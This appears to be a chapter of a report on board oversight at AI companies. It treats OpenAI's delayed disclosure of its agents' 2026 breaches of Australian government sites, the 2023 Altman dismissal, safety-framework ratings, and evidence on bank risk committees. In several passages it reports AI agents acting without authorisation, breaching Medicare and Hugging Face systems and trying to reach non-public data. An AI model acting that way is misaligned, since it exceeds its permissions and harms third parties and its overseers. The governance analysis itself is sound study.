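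The government was slow too. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about OpenAI's email until nine days after it was sent. OpenAI could probably have avoided most of that delay by phoning the right official, but it is not solely to blame for how an agency handled its email.

The public learned of the Medicare breach on 23 September from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, not from OpenAI. He described it in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. A week earlier, when Australians still did not know about the breach, the company had published six reports of models behaving in ways it did not intend, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how it would disclose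 such cases.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised on 28 September for its agents' breach of Australian government websites. According to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), the company had waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated this explanation at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, but accepted that OpenAI should have shared partial information sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. Sending that email counts in the company's favour, but Kwon's admission also means that the government depended entirely on OpenAI to come forward.

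Altman declined to appear at the hearing (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*), so another executive, Kwon, spoke for the company. OpenAI is not known to have disclosed when its directors learned of the breach, whether the safety committee discussed it or whether any director objected to the wait.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether executives told the directors about the incident in August. If they did, the board let the company go a month without telling a foreign government, and correcting that might mean replacing directors. If executives told them nothing, the board lacked a way to hear about a serious incident, which calls for better reporting and perhaps a change of executives.

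American rules would probably not have required disclosure. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach seems to fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Securities rules make listed companies disclose major cyberattacks within four business days of deciding that the attacks matter to investors. But those rules cover attacks on a company's own systems and data, and OpenAI's agent had attacked someone else's.

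### Leaving the choice to the company

No law clearly applied, so OpenAI relied on its own criteria. It judged that the agent's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not need disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access", Smalley and Greig report. But according to the timeline in Information Age, the agent tried to reach non-public data there before it turned to Medicare. Even a failed attempt is a useful warning, and the institute might have wanted to know about it.

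OpenAI's record on other incidents is similar. It confirmed the July attack on Hugging Face five days after Hugging Face made it public. Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki, and disclosed this only after independent researchers revealed it. By October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to its agents' activity. Later that month it disclosed four more incidents, two of which it rated "critical". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company took months to discover or disclose them.

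According to Information Age, OpenAI was later spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for old incidents. It also promised to notify victims immediately. OpenAI is hard to compare with its competitors because they, too, decide what to reveal. Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but by late September it had not named them. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company would report a breach "within a matter of days or sooner".

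A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating the Hugging Face attack. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect management's decisions may end up helping the company defend itself. Neglecting the directors' decisions carries the same risk. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack with chapters on security, alignment and its plans for improvement, but none of the headings mentions the board or its safety committee. Investigators can demand board papers, and should do so to find out what the directors knew about the earlier warnings.

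### The case for confidentiality

Boards have good reasons not to publish everything. If the invented company announced that one trick had beaten its safeguard six times, criminals would start looking for the trick. Services Australia's portal was still vulnerable when OpenAI found the breach, so a public announcement in August could have attracted other attackers. The risk of further attacks is a strong reason to delay telling the public, but also a reason to tell the website's owner at once.

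Directors may also speak less freely if they expect outsiders to read their words. Some evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, which agreed in 1993 to publish old transcripts of the meetings where its officials set interest rates. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, compares the discussions before and after that change. Less experienced members came better prepared and cited more data, but they also became more reluctant to debate the decision itself. The paper concludes that the benefits probably outweighed the harm. A summary that names nobody should inhibit directors much less than a full transcript.

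The risk of litigation gives boards a more self-interested reason to stay quiet. If a board admitted that a committee had found a safeguard inadequate, shareholders, victims and prosecutors could use the admission against the company. A company that publishes legal advice can also lose the right to keep related advice secret. But a board that releases nothing for fear of lawsuits is protecting itself from the people it should answer to. Legislators could reduce the problem by barring plaintiffs from using an honest published summary as proof of liability, while leaving them free to use the underlying facts.

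### Partial disclosure

A board could report confidentially to a regulator. Bank supervisors already read boards' minutes and papers, and the law generally keeps what they learn secret. A regulator can see details that would be dangerous to publish and compare one developer's board with another's, but the public would have to trust it to act. SB 53's quarterly summaries are a modest version of this, although they describe the company's risks and leave out its directors' decisions. They go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes and would need AI specialists to make good use of them.

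Published summaries of a committee's findings would let outsiders judge for themselves. Under Britain's code for listed companies, the audit committee should each year describe the significant issues it considered in the accounts and how it dealt with them. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, the board should also declare whether the company's most important controls worked. A company that departs from the code must explain why.

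A safety committee could do the same for AI. The invented company's committee might report that it had refused a general release because a safeguard had let through three times as many attacks in a test as the board's limit implied, and that the safeguard had met the limit when retested two months later. This would reveal to criminals that the safeguard once had a weakness, but not what it was. Customers and neighbours would learn that the committee had acted on a bad result.

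A committee that writes its own summary will be tempted to leave out its mistakes. An outside auditor could compare the summary with the minutes to check that nothing important is missing. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make independent verification mandatory and might provide such a check. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, notes that OpenAI supports this provision. Verifiers would need access to board papers as well as models. Without the board papers, they could tell the public only about the company's technology.

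Publishing board records after a delay would protect candour. The Federal Reserve tries to do this by holding back its transcripts for about five years, but that seems too long for AI. A transcript of the directors' discussion of Astra would appear in 2031, by which time most of the models and perhaps most of the directors would have changed. A one-year delay would be more useful, with details of any safeguard still in use kept secret for longer.

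Incidents need a faster procedure, in which the company tells the victim privately within days and the public once the victim has fixed the flaw. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome. Its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which could require each report to include the date executives informed the board. The date would be useless to an attacker, but in the Medicare case Australians would have learned from it whether OpenAI's directors knew about the breach during the month the company kept quiet.

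## OpenAI's removal of its chief executive in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He was back in the job within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Outsiders seldom learn what the directors of an AI company knew or why they voted as they did. This case is the main exception, because most of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

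Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that Musk lost his $150 billion suit in May 2026. Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors.

### Six directors

The nonprofit that governed OpenAI in 2023 had created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. Under the documents that investors and employees signed, the nonprofit kept control, investors' returns had a cap, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company. Directors with a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Bylaws from 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but could not elect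 or remove directors.

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. They needed Sutskever's vote for a majority.

Sutskever had wanted Altman replaced for at least a year. In the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said this hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

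That majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2024), she says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever testified that he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and that he had at one point supported removing her. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that Toner's removal would have let Altman appoint loyal directors and control the board permanently. With five directors left, Altman and Brockman would have needed only one more vote for a majority, so the outsiders had reason to act quickly.

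### Why the directors lost trust

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). By her account, Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each problem, and the four directors took years to conclude that they couldn't believe him. McCauley described "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

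The board acted on complaints from inside the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). She gave Sutskever screenshots of messages. After the outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, he put the screenshots into a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

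Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outsiders, in a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". But he had checked little of what Murati told him. The memo named people who could confirm parts of it, but he recalled no discussion with other directors about interviewing those people. Asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The outsiders talked to Murati directly, and Toner testified that those conversations were a significant factor in their decision.

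Altman disputes the accusation. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

### From dismissal to return

The four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November, as Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. They expected Brockman to stay on as an executive, but he resigned.

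Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of the removal. He testified that he couldn't get clear reasons from the directors afterwards, and called the affair "amateur city" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar.

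Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that allowing its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner said it would be consistent. He also testified that the directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as more supportive, but the talks ended because of practical obstacles.

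On Sunday 19 November the directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. In a new statement they blamed Altman's "lack of transparency", again without examples. Shear threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 700 of roughly 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), Sutskever later testified that he had feared the company would be destroyed and that his reversal was "a Hail Mary".

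On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him on a new board that initially excluded Altman. Musk's 2024 complaint alleges that Altman and Microsoft forced out the old majority and picked compliant successors, according to the text reproduced in HackerNoon's *Microsoft's Shadow Looms Over OpenAI*. Jurors saw messages in which Altman and Nadella discussed board candidates. Altman testified that the outgoing board had formally rehired him and appointed the new one, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Both accounts could be accurate, because the old board could have formally made these decisions while under pressure.

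### The outside review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal and that the old board's public statement had given its reasons accurately. The directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but they had dismissed Altman on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let him answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor said WilmerHale had also found that the directors acted in good faith.

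WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This only partly clears him, because a board can dismiss a chief executive without proof of misconduct if it no longer trusts what he tells it.

The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that reinstated him as chief executive, so they had some reason to prefer a finding that supported it. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The summary's criticism of both sides is mildly reassuring, but outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence.

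### Did safety play a part?

WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner had told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the issue was trust, not AI safety (Fortune (2023)). Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related".

Yet some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety procedures. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed approval from OpenAI's internal safety board. In 2025 Sutskever admitted that he had heard this only second-hand and didn't know whether the safety board had reviewed the model. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, Murati later testified first-hand that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip the review, and that she did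 not believe he was telling the truth.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India as another red flag for the board. Microsoft had tested the model there in its Bing search engine before the safety board approved it.

These accounts are compatible if the directors doubted that Altman would tell them about a dangerous model but did not think any particular model was dangerous. David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that a board cannot accept a false statement about a safety review even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of events. His principle is sound because directors who act only when the lie concerns a dangerous model may act too late.

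The dismissal was therefore partly about the board's ability to oversee safety. Because the board wasn't trying to stop a release, the case is much better evidence about whether a board can remove a chief executive than about whether it can hold back a product.

### Legal power and practical power

A board can have the legal right to make a decision but lack the practical power to make it last when other people can respond. Altman made this distinction in a podcast that lawyers raised at the trial, saying the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure.

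The directors met some of the conditions for holding management to account. They had enough votes to remove Altman and had heard from other executives, though they had checked too little of what they heard. The three outside directors held no equity in OpenAI. Sutskever had vested shares worth about $4 billion, yet he voted for a decision that put them at risk. He later changed his mind about the decision, and testified that he was not worried about losing the shares when he did so.

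The directors' practical power depended on people who could leave or withhold resources. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. An employee hoping to sell $1 million of shares could have lost all of it if colleagues walked out and the company collapsed. Supporting Altman's return was the obvious way to protect the sale, and Microsoft had promised to match employees' pay if he didn't return. Each signature on the employees' letter also made staying look riskier to those who had not yet signed. The letter is therefore strong evidence of what employees would do, but weaker evidence of their views on Altman's honesty.

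Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to use its technology. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have a position in the technology if OpenAI collapsed. Microsoft could probably have continued without the nonprofit, which would have struggled without Microsoft.

The same problem could deter a well-meaning board at the invented $2 billion company. Suppose its directors consider dismissing the chief executive to stop the release that would cost society $400 million on balance. If there is a one-in-four chance that the staff walk out and leave the company worthless, the expected loss is $500 million, so even directors who count everyone's losses equally would hesitate. A walkout might not stop the release either, if a competitor hired the engineers to finish the work. Directors who only want to stop one product should usually refuse to approve it rather than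 dismiss the chief executive, because that gives staff much less reason to leave.

### Competing lessons

One explanation for the directors' failure is that they prepared badly and explained too little. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors had not secured Murati's public support before naming her as Altman's successor, and Shear, whom they chose next, demanded the evidence for the dismissal. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) notes that Murati joined the open rebellion. Toner blamed Murati for not telling staff that she had raised concerns herself. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati had waited to find out which side would win without realising that her own choice would help decide it.

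A better-prepared board could have hired lawyers to interview the people named in the memo, agreed on a successor who would defend the decision, and given Microsoft and the staff a few documented examples on the first day. The directors' fear that Altman would outmanoeuvre them may justify their secrecy before the vote, but it is a poor reason for saying so little once he knew he had been fired.

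Still, a fuller explanation might not have been enough, since Murati and Sutskever knew the accusations better than almost anyone and both signed the letter. Their example supports the more pessimistic view that no board can hold out against its staff and its source of capital. The board of the supermarket chain Market Basket faced similar pressure in 2014 after it dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas as president. Employees and customers stayed away for weeks, and the other shareholders eventually sold him control.

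But boards and investors do remove popular founders. In 2017 Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber after five large investors demanded it. More than 1,000 employees, a minority of the staff, petitioned for his return, but he did not get the job back. OpenAI's directors had neither investors nor staff on their side, so their defeat doesn't show that a board backed by either group would also lose.

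Others could see the outcome as proper accountability. Employees and investors are stakeholders, and more than nine in ten employees rejected the decision. Employees also saw Altman at work far more often than the part-time directors did. On this view, the directors made a mistake by risking the organisation's destruction without a full inquiry. No shareholder could vote them out, but the people who would have suffered much of the harm held them accountable, and Altman's return corrected the mistake.

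This is a reasonable defence of the staff's right to object, but it doesn't make the result accountable to everyone with a stake. The nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, and the public had no part in the negotiations. The two groups that prevailed could threaten to leave or to hire people away, and both had money at stake. They also judged the decision without seeing the evidence, which was largely the directors' fault.

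The case for better preparation has the most evidence, but the board would have had to win over Microsoft or a large part of the staff as part of that preparation, which is hard to do in a weekend.

### What OpenAI has changed since

The new board adopted governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, created new committees, and announced the staff hotline. It also recruited directors with experience of running large organisations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have since brought such expertise to the Foundation's board.

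| Weakness in 2023 | Later change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Directors relied on Altman and a few executives for information | A hotline, and a safety committee that receives briefings | The directors are not known to have their own staff for oversight |
| A small board with little experience | A larger board with more business and technical experience | Most directors sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company |
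| No full inquiry and a vague explanation | General governance guidelines | No published procedure for investigating or explaining a dismissal |
| Staff could lose their equity in a crisis | None that reduces this pressure | Their shares are worth far more |
| Dependence on Microsoft | OpenAI also buys computing power from other suppliers | Microsoft has a large stake and rights to the technology |

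The 2025 restructuring clarified the Foundation's control over who sits on the company's board, but it made Altman harder to dismiss. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports, citing an analysis by Schizer, that two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors must now agree to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do so.

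The 2023 decision would have met the new requirement, because all three non-employee directors supported it. The rule matters more on a larger board. If the company's board consists of the nine people who also sit on the Foundation's, and Altman is the only employee among them, six of the other eight must vote to dismiss him, so any three of them can block his dismissal. The Foundation could try to get around those three by replacing the company's directors, but mostly the same people would make that decision.

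None of these changes makes a walkout less likely. Investors' returns are no longer capped. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI was worth $852 billion by May 2026, roughly ten times its value in the planned share sale of 2023. Brockman, who resigned in solidarity with Altman in November 2023, testified that his stake had reached nearly $30 billion.

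## Whether board oversight reduces risk

The 2023 crisis happened at one company, so it can't show whether boards in general make companies safer. To show that they do, researchers would need evidence that companies have oversight bodies, that these bodies change what managers do, and that the changes reduce harm. A safety committee may never change a decision, and one that changes many may still fail to prevent a serious accident. Researchers know a good deal about which companies have committees but very little about how much harm those committees prevent.

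### Grading AI companies on paper

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, published the most detailed comparison of their approaches in December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Practices scored 0% if the framework did not mention them and 100% if they met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

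The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an earlier set of scores on the same criteria in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The main criterion for boards, in its wording, is that the board "has a committee that provides oversight over all decisions involving risk".

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on this criterion in December. OpenAI's framework lets its Safety and Security Committee demand reports from executives and lets the board reverse their decisions. Naver's framework gives the board or its risk management committee the final decision. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board approved changes to the policy and received reports but had no designated risk committee. The other nine developers scored 10% or less.

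Another criterion covers oversight bodies outside the board. Anthropic scored 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI scored 0%. The 2025 indicator weights the two criteria equally, so Anthropic leads 50% to 45%. The trust can replace most of Anthropic's directors, so a ranking that leaves it out is misleading.

The rest of the three lines also scored low. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for internal audit, and none described a central team that coordinates all the company's work on AI risk. The median score for risk governance was 20%, but a developer that copied the best practice among its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have simply not adopted existing governance practices, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented.

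These scores are based on what companies publish, and a company may do more or less than that. For example, xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The researchers also checked whether a framework describes a process but did not judge the quality of the process, so a committee that approved everything could score as well as one that asked hard questions. SaferAI discloses a small conflict of interest, having helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

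### Newer ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies, none higher than a C+ overall. Seven experts assigned the grades using evidence up to 3 June, mostly published by the companies themselves. They gave Anthropic a B and OpenAI a C for governance and accountability, although OpenAI had scored far higher for its board committee. The difference is largely because three of the category's four indicators concern whistleblowing and only one concerns company structure. The grade is therefore weak evidence of whether a board can stop a release.

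| Company | Board risk committee, December 2025 | All risk governance, December 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 | The board's role in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 35% | C | A safety committee oversees decisions, and the board can reverse them |
| Naver | 90% | 18% | Not graded | The board or its risk committee makes the final decisions |
| Anthropic | 25% | 49% | B | Receives risk reports and must approve some of them |
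| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 12% | C- | No board committee named |
| Meta | 10% or less | 15% | D+ | General oversight, with no stated power over releases |
| xAI | 10% or less | 16% | F | No oversight body named |

The Future of Life Institute's comparison of the frameworks is more useful here than its grades. Meta's framework, revised in April 2026, has the board oversee product and regulatory compliance "across all lines of defense" but gives the directors no specific power over development or release. Google DeepMind's framework, updated the same month, doesn't name a board committee, and the institute could not tell which body, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives.

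SaferAI's 25% score for Anthropic is out of date because SaferAI finished grading before the new version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which GovAI dates to 24 February 2026. The new version gives the board and the trust a vote on some risk reports, but it also drops the promise to pause, so the directors now oversee a weaker limit.

Google, Meta and SpaceX have since agreed under the White House accord to aim for independent board committees. Their scores should rise sharply if they mention the committees in their frameworks, whether or not any committee has changed a decision.

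Two incidents in the summer of 2026 allow a rough check on the scores. OpenAI tied for the highest score on board oversight, but its agents broke into an Australian government portal in June and Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has not shown that its safety committee heard the earlier warnings. This shows that a company can have an excellent committee on paper while its directors may not hear what they need to know. It doesn't prove that the committee made no difference, because the committee may have prevented other incidents, and companies with lower scores may have had incidents they never disclosed.

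### Do the structures change behaviour?

Surveys in other industries have found that most organisations with internal auditors follow the three lines model. The share was 75% in a worldwide survey in 2015. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, conducted by Marc Eulerich, a professor of internal auditing, it was 88% overall and 96% in financial institutions. But both surveys covered only internal auditors, so organisations without any were left out, and the respondents belong to the profession that promotes the model.

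A better test compares similar parts of the same organisation. Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2020), in *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?*, matched business units that had been internally audited with units that had not. The heads of the audited units reported larger falls in risk and larger improvements in performance. Because each pair belonged to one company, a change that affected the whole company, such as a new chief executive or a recession, could not explain the difference.

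However, the outcome was managers' perception of risk, and a manager who has just passed an audit may perceive less risk even if the risk has not fallen. Auditors also tend to visit units that look troubled, and a unit in an unusually bad year will often improve without help. Matching removes this problem only if the researchers can match units on whatever worried the auditors.

Carcello and colleagues also found larger reductions in perceived risk at companies that use internal audit to train future managers. Schuett sees this practice as a threat to independence. Both could be right. Ambitious trainees may give better advice, or they may write gentler reports that reassure managers, and a survey of managers can't distinguish between the two.

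Schuett cites other studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, better financial results and less fraud. The link with financial results may arise because profitable companies can more easily afford auditors. One of the fraud studies, by Paul Coram, Colin Ferguson and Robyn Moroney (2008), used a survey of organisations in Australia and New Zealand and found that those with internal audit were more likely to detect and report theft by staff and others. This is evidence of better detection, but not of less theft. Incident counts are therefore an unreliable way to judge oversight, because a company that starts looking harder will at first appear to be getting worse, as OpenAI did when it began searching its old records.

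Research on product recalls bears more directly on whether directors affect other people's safety. In *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (2021), Kaitlin Wowak, George Ball, Corinne Post and David Ketchen studied 4,271 recalls by 92 listed makers of medical products. Companies with women on the board announced the most serious recalls about four weeks sooner than those with all-male boards. Companies that appoint women may differ in other ways, so the women may not have caused the faster recalls. But the result suggests that a board's membership can affect even decisions that managers usually prepare.

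### Banks in the crisis of 2008

Banks offer the best evidence on risk committees and chief risk officers, because many had them before the 2008 financial crisis, which hit all banks at once. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength of risk management at about 70 large American bank holding companies (companies that own banks). A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives or its risk committee met often. Banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a smaller risk of extreme losses during it.

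Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that American banks did better in the financial crisis when the chief risk officer reported to the board and not to the chief executive. Ordinary measures of good governance made little difference or were associated with worse results. In *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz found that large banks with more shareholder-friendly boards performed significantly worse. Before the crisis, those boards may have encouraged the risks that shareholders wanted.

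None of these comparisons proves that risk officers made banks safer. Cautious leaders may both pay a risk officer well and lend carefully, in which case their caution could explain the bank's safety. Statisticians call this a selection effect because the banks chose whether to have a strong risk officer.

Selection can also make good oversight look harmful. Suppose complex banks have a 10% chance of failing and simple banks 1%, and a risk committee cuts the chance by a fifth. If only the complex banks set up committees, 8% of the banks with committees will fail, compared with 1% of those without. The committees will appear to make failure eight times as likely, even though they reduced it. A comparison of AI developers would be misleading in a similar way, since the companies with the most elaborate oversight also build some of the most dangerous models.

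Reverse causation means that the supposed effect is really the cause. Boeing set up its board safety committee because of two crashes, so a researcher who only correlated committees with accidents might wrongly conclude that the committee caused the crashes.

### What happened when the law required committees

A law that forces companies to change reduces these problems, because the companies no longer choose whether to change. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) treated the law as a natural experiment.

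The researchers used two methods to test whether requiring banks to add a committee reduced risk. The first, difference-in-differences, compares changes in two groups over the same period. Suppose a measure of risk falls from 10 to 7 at banks that had to add a committee and from 9 to 6 at banks that did not have to. Risk fell by 3 in both groups, so the comparison shows no effect from the committees. The second method, regression discontinuity, compares banks just above a size threshold with banks just below it, which should be alike in most other respects.

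Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that bank risk fell after the law passed. But the later version of their paper, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reports no evidence that the committees or the risk officers caused a change. According to a summary by Drexel University, where one of the researchers works, banks also began to pay more attention to risk, but this was unrelated to the new requirements.

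The result is stronger for committees than for risk officers, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues found too few banks with between $20 billion and $80 billion of assets to test the second threshold using regression discontinuity. Failing to find an effect also does not prove that there is none, especially for rare disasters, which few banks experience in any period.

The result has several possible explanations. Some banks may have treated the requirement as a formality or filled the committee with directors who couldn't recognise a serious problem. Others already had what the law required. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* recounts that Fifth Third, a bank in Cincinnati, had renamed its compliance committee a risk and compliance committee in 2003.

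A more troubling explanation is that the committees worked as intended but were not intended to reduce risk. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues argue that a risk committee can be valuable to a bank without making it safer. They found that many large, complex banks had set up committees before the law required it, and that doing so did not reduce risk on average. Their interviews with people who knew the committees' work partly supported the theory.

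This would make sense if a committee's job is to help the bank take the right amount of risk for its shareholders, which sometimes means telling managers to take more. At the hypothetical $2 billion company, such a committee might ask why management was hesitating over the dangerous release.

Together, the bank studies provide some evidence that a risk officer with high status and direct access to the board reduces risk, but almost no evidence that merely requiring a company to set up a committee makes it safer.

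### Criticisms of the three lines model

In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards blamed the three lines model for some of the banks' failings before 2008, concluding that it had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had blurred responsibilities between the lines, and staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge those who brought in revenue.

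A false sense of security can cancel out the benefit of an extra check. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 70% of dangerous flaws if they worked alone and carefully. Together they would catch 91%. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 45%, together they will catch about 70%, the same as one careful reviewer. A board can counter this by giving each line different questions to answer. The model is meant to achieve this, but setting it out in a diagram doesn't ensure that it happens in practice.

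*The “Four Lines of Defence Model” for Financial Institutions* (2015), written by Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto and published by the Bank for International Settlements, criticised the model from within bank supervision. The paper points out that people in the first line have to control risks while earning rewards for taking them. The board decides how to pay people and can change those rewards, but a company can follow the model completely and still leave its strongest incentives unchanged.

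Arndorfer and Minto also thought that the second line often lacked independence and expertise. This objection seems even stronger at an AI developer, because anyone who can tell whether a safeguard test is sound could also get a job building models. Stelling and colleagues found only one framework, Anthropic's, that described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and they could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. This officer, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves releases together with the chief executive, so the job looks more like first-line work.

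Another criticism is that managers filter what the board hears, even from internal auditors. The Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) describes research by Larry Rittenberg and a colleague, who found widespread attempts to make auditors drop or soften damaging findings or stay away from high-risk parts of the business. The pressure ranged from budget cuts to physical threats. The model makes auditors answer to the board to protect them, but the research suggests that this protection often fails, perhaps because auditors work beside managers every day and see directors only a few times a year.

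### Four lines or five

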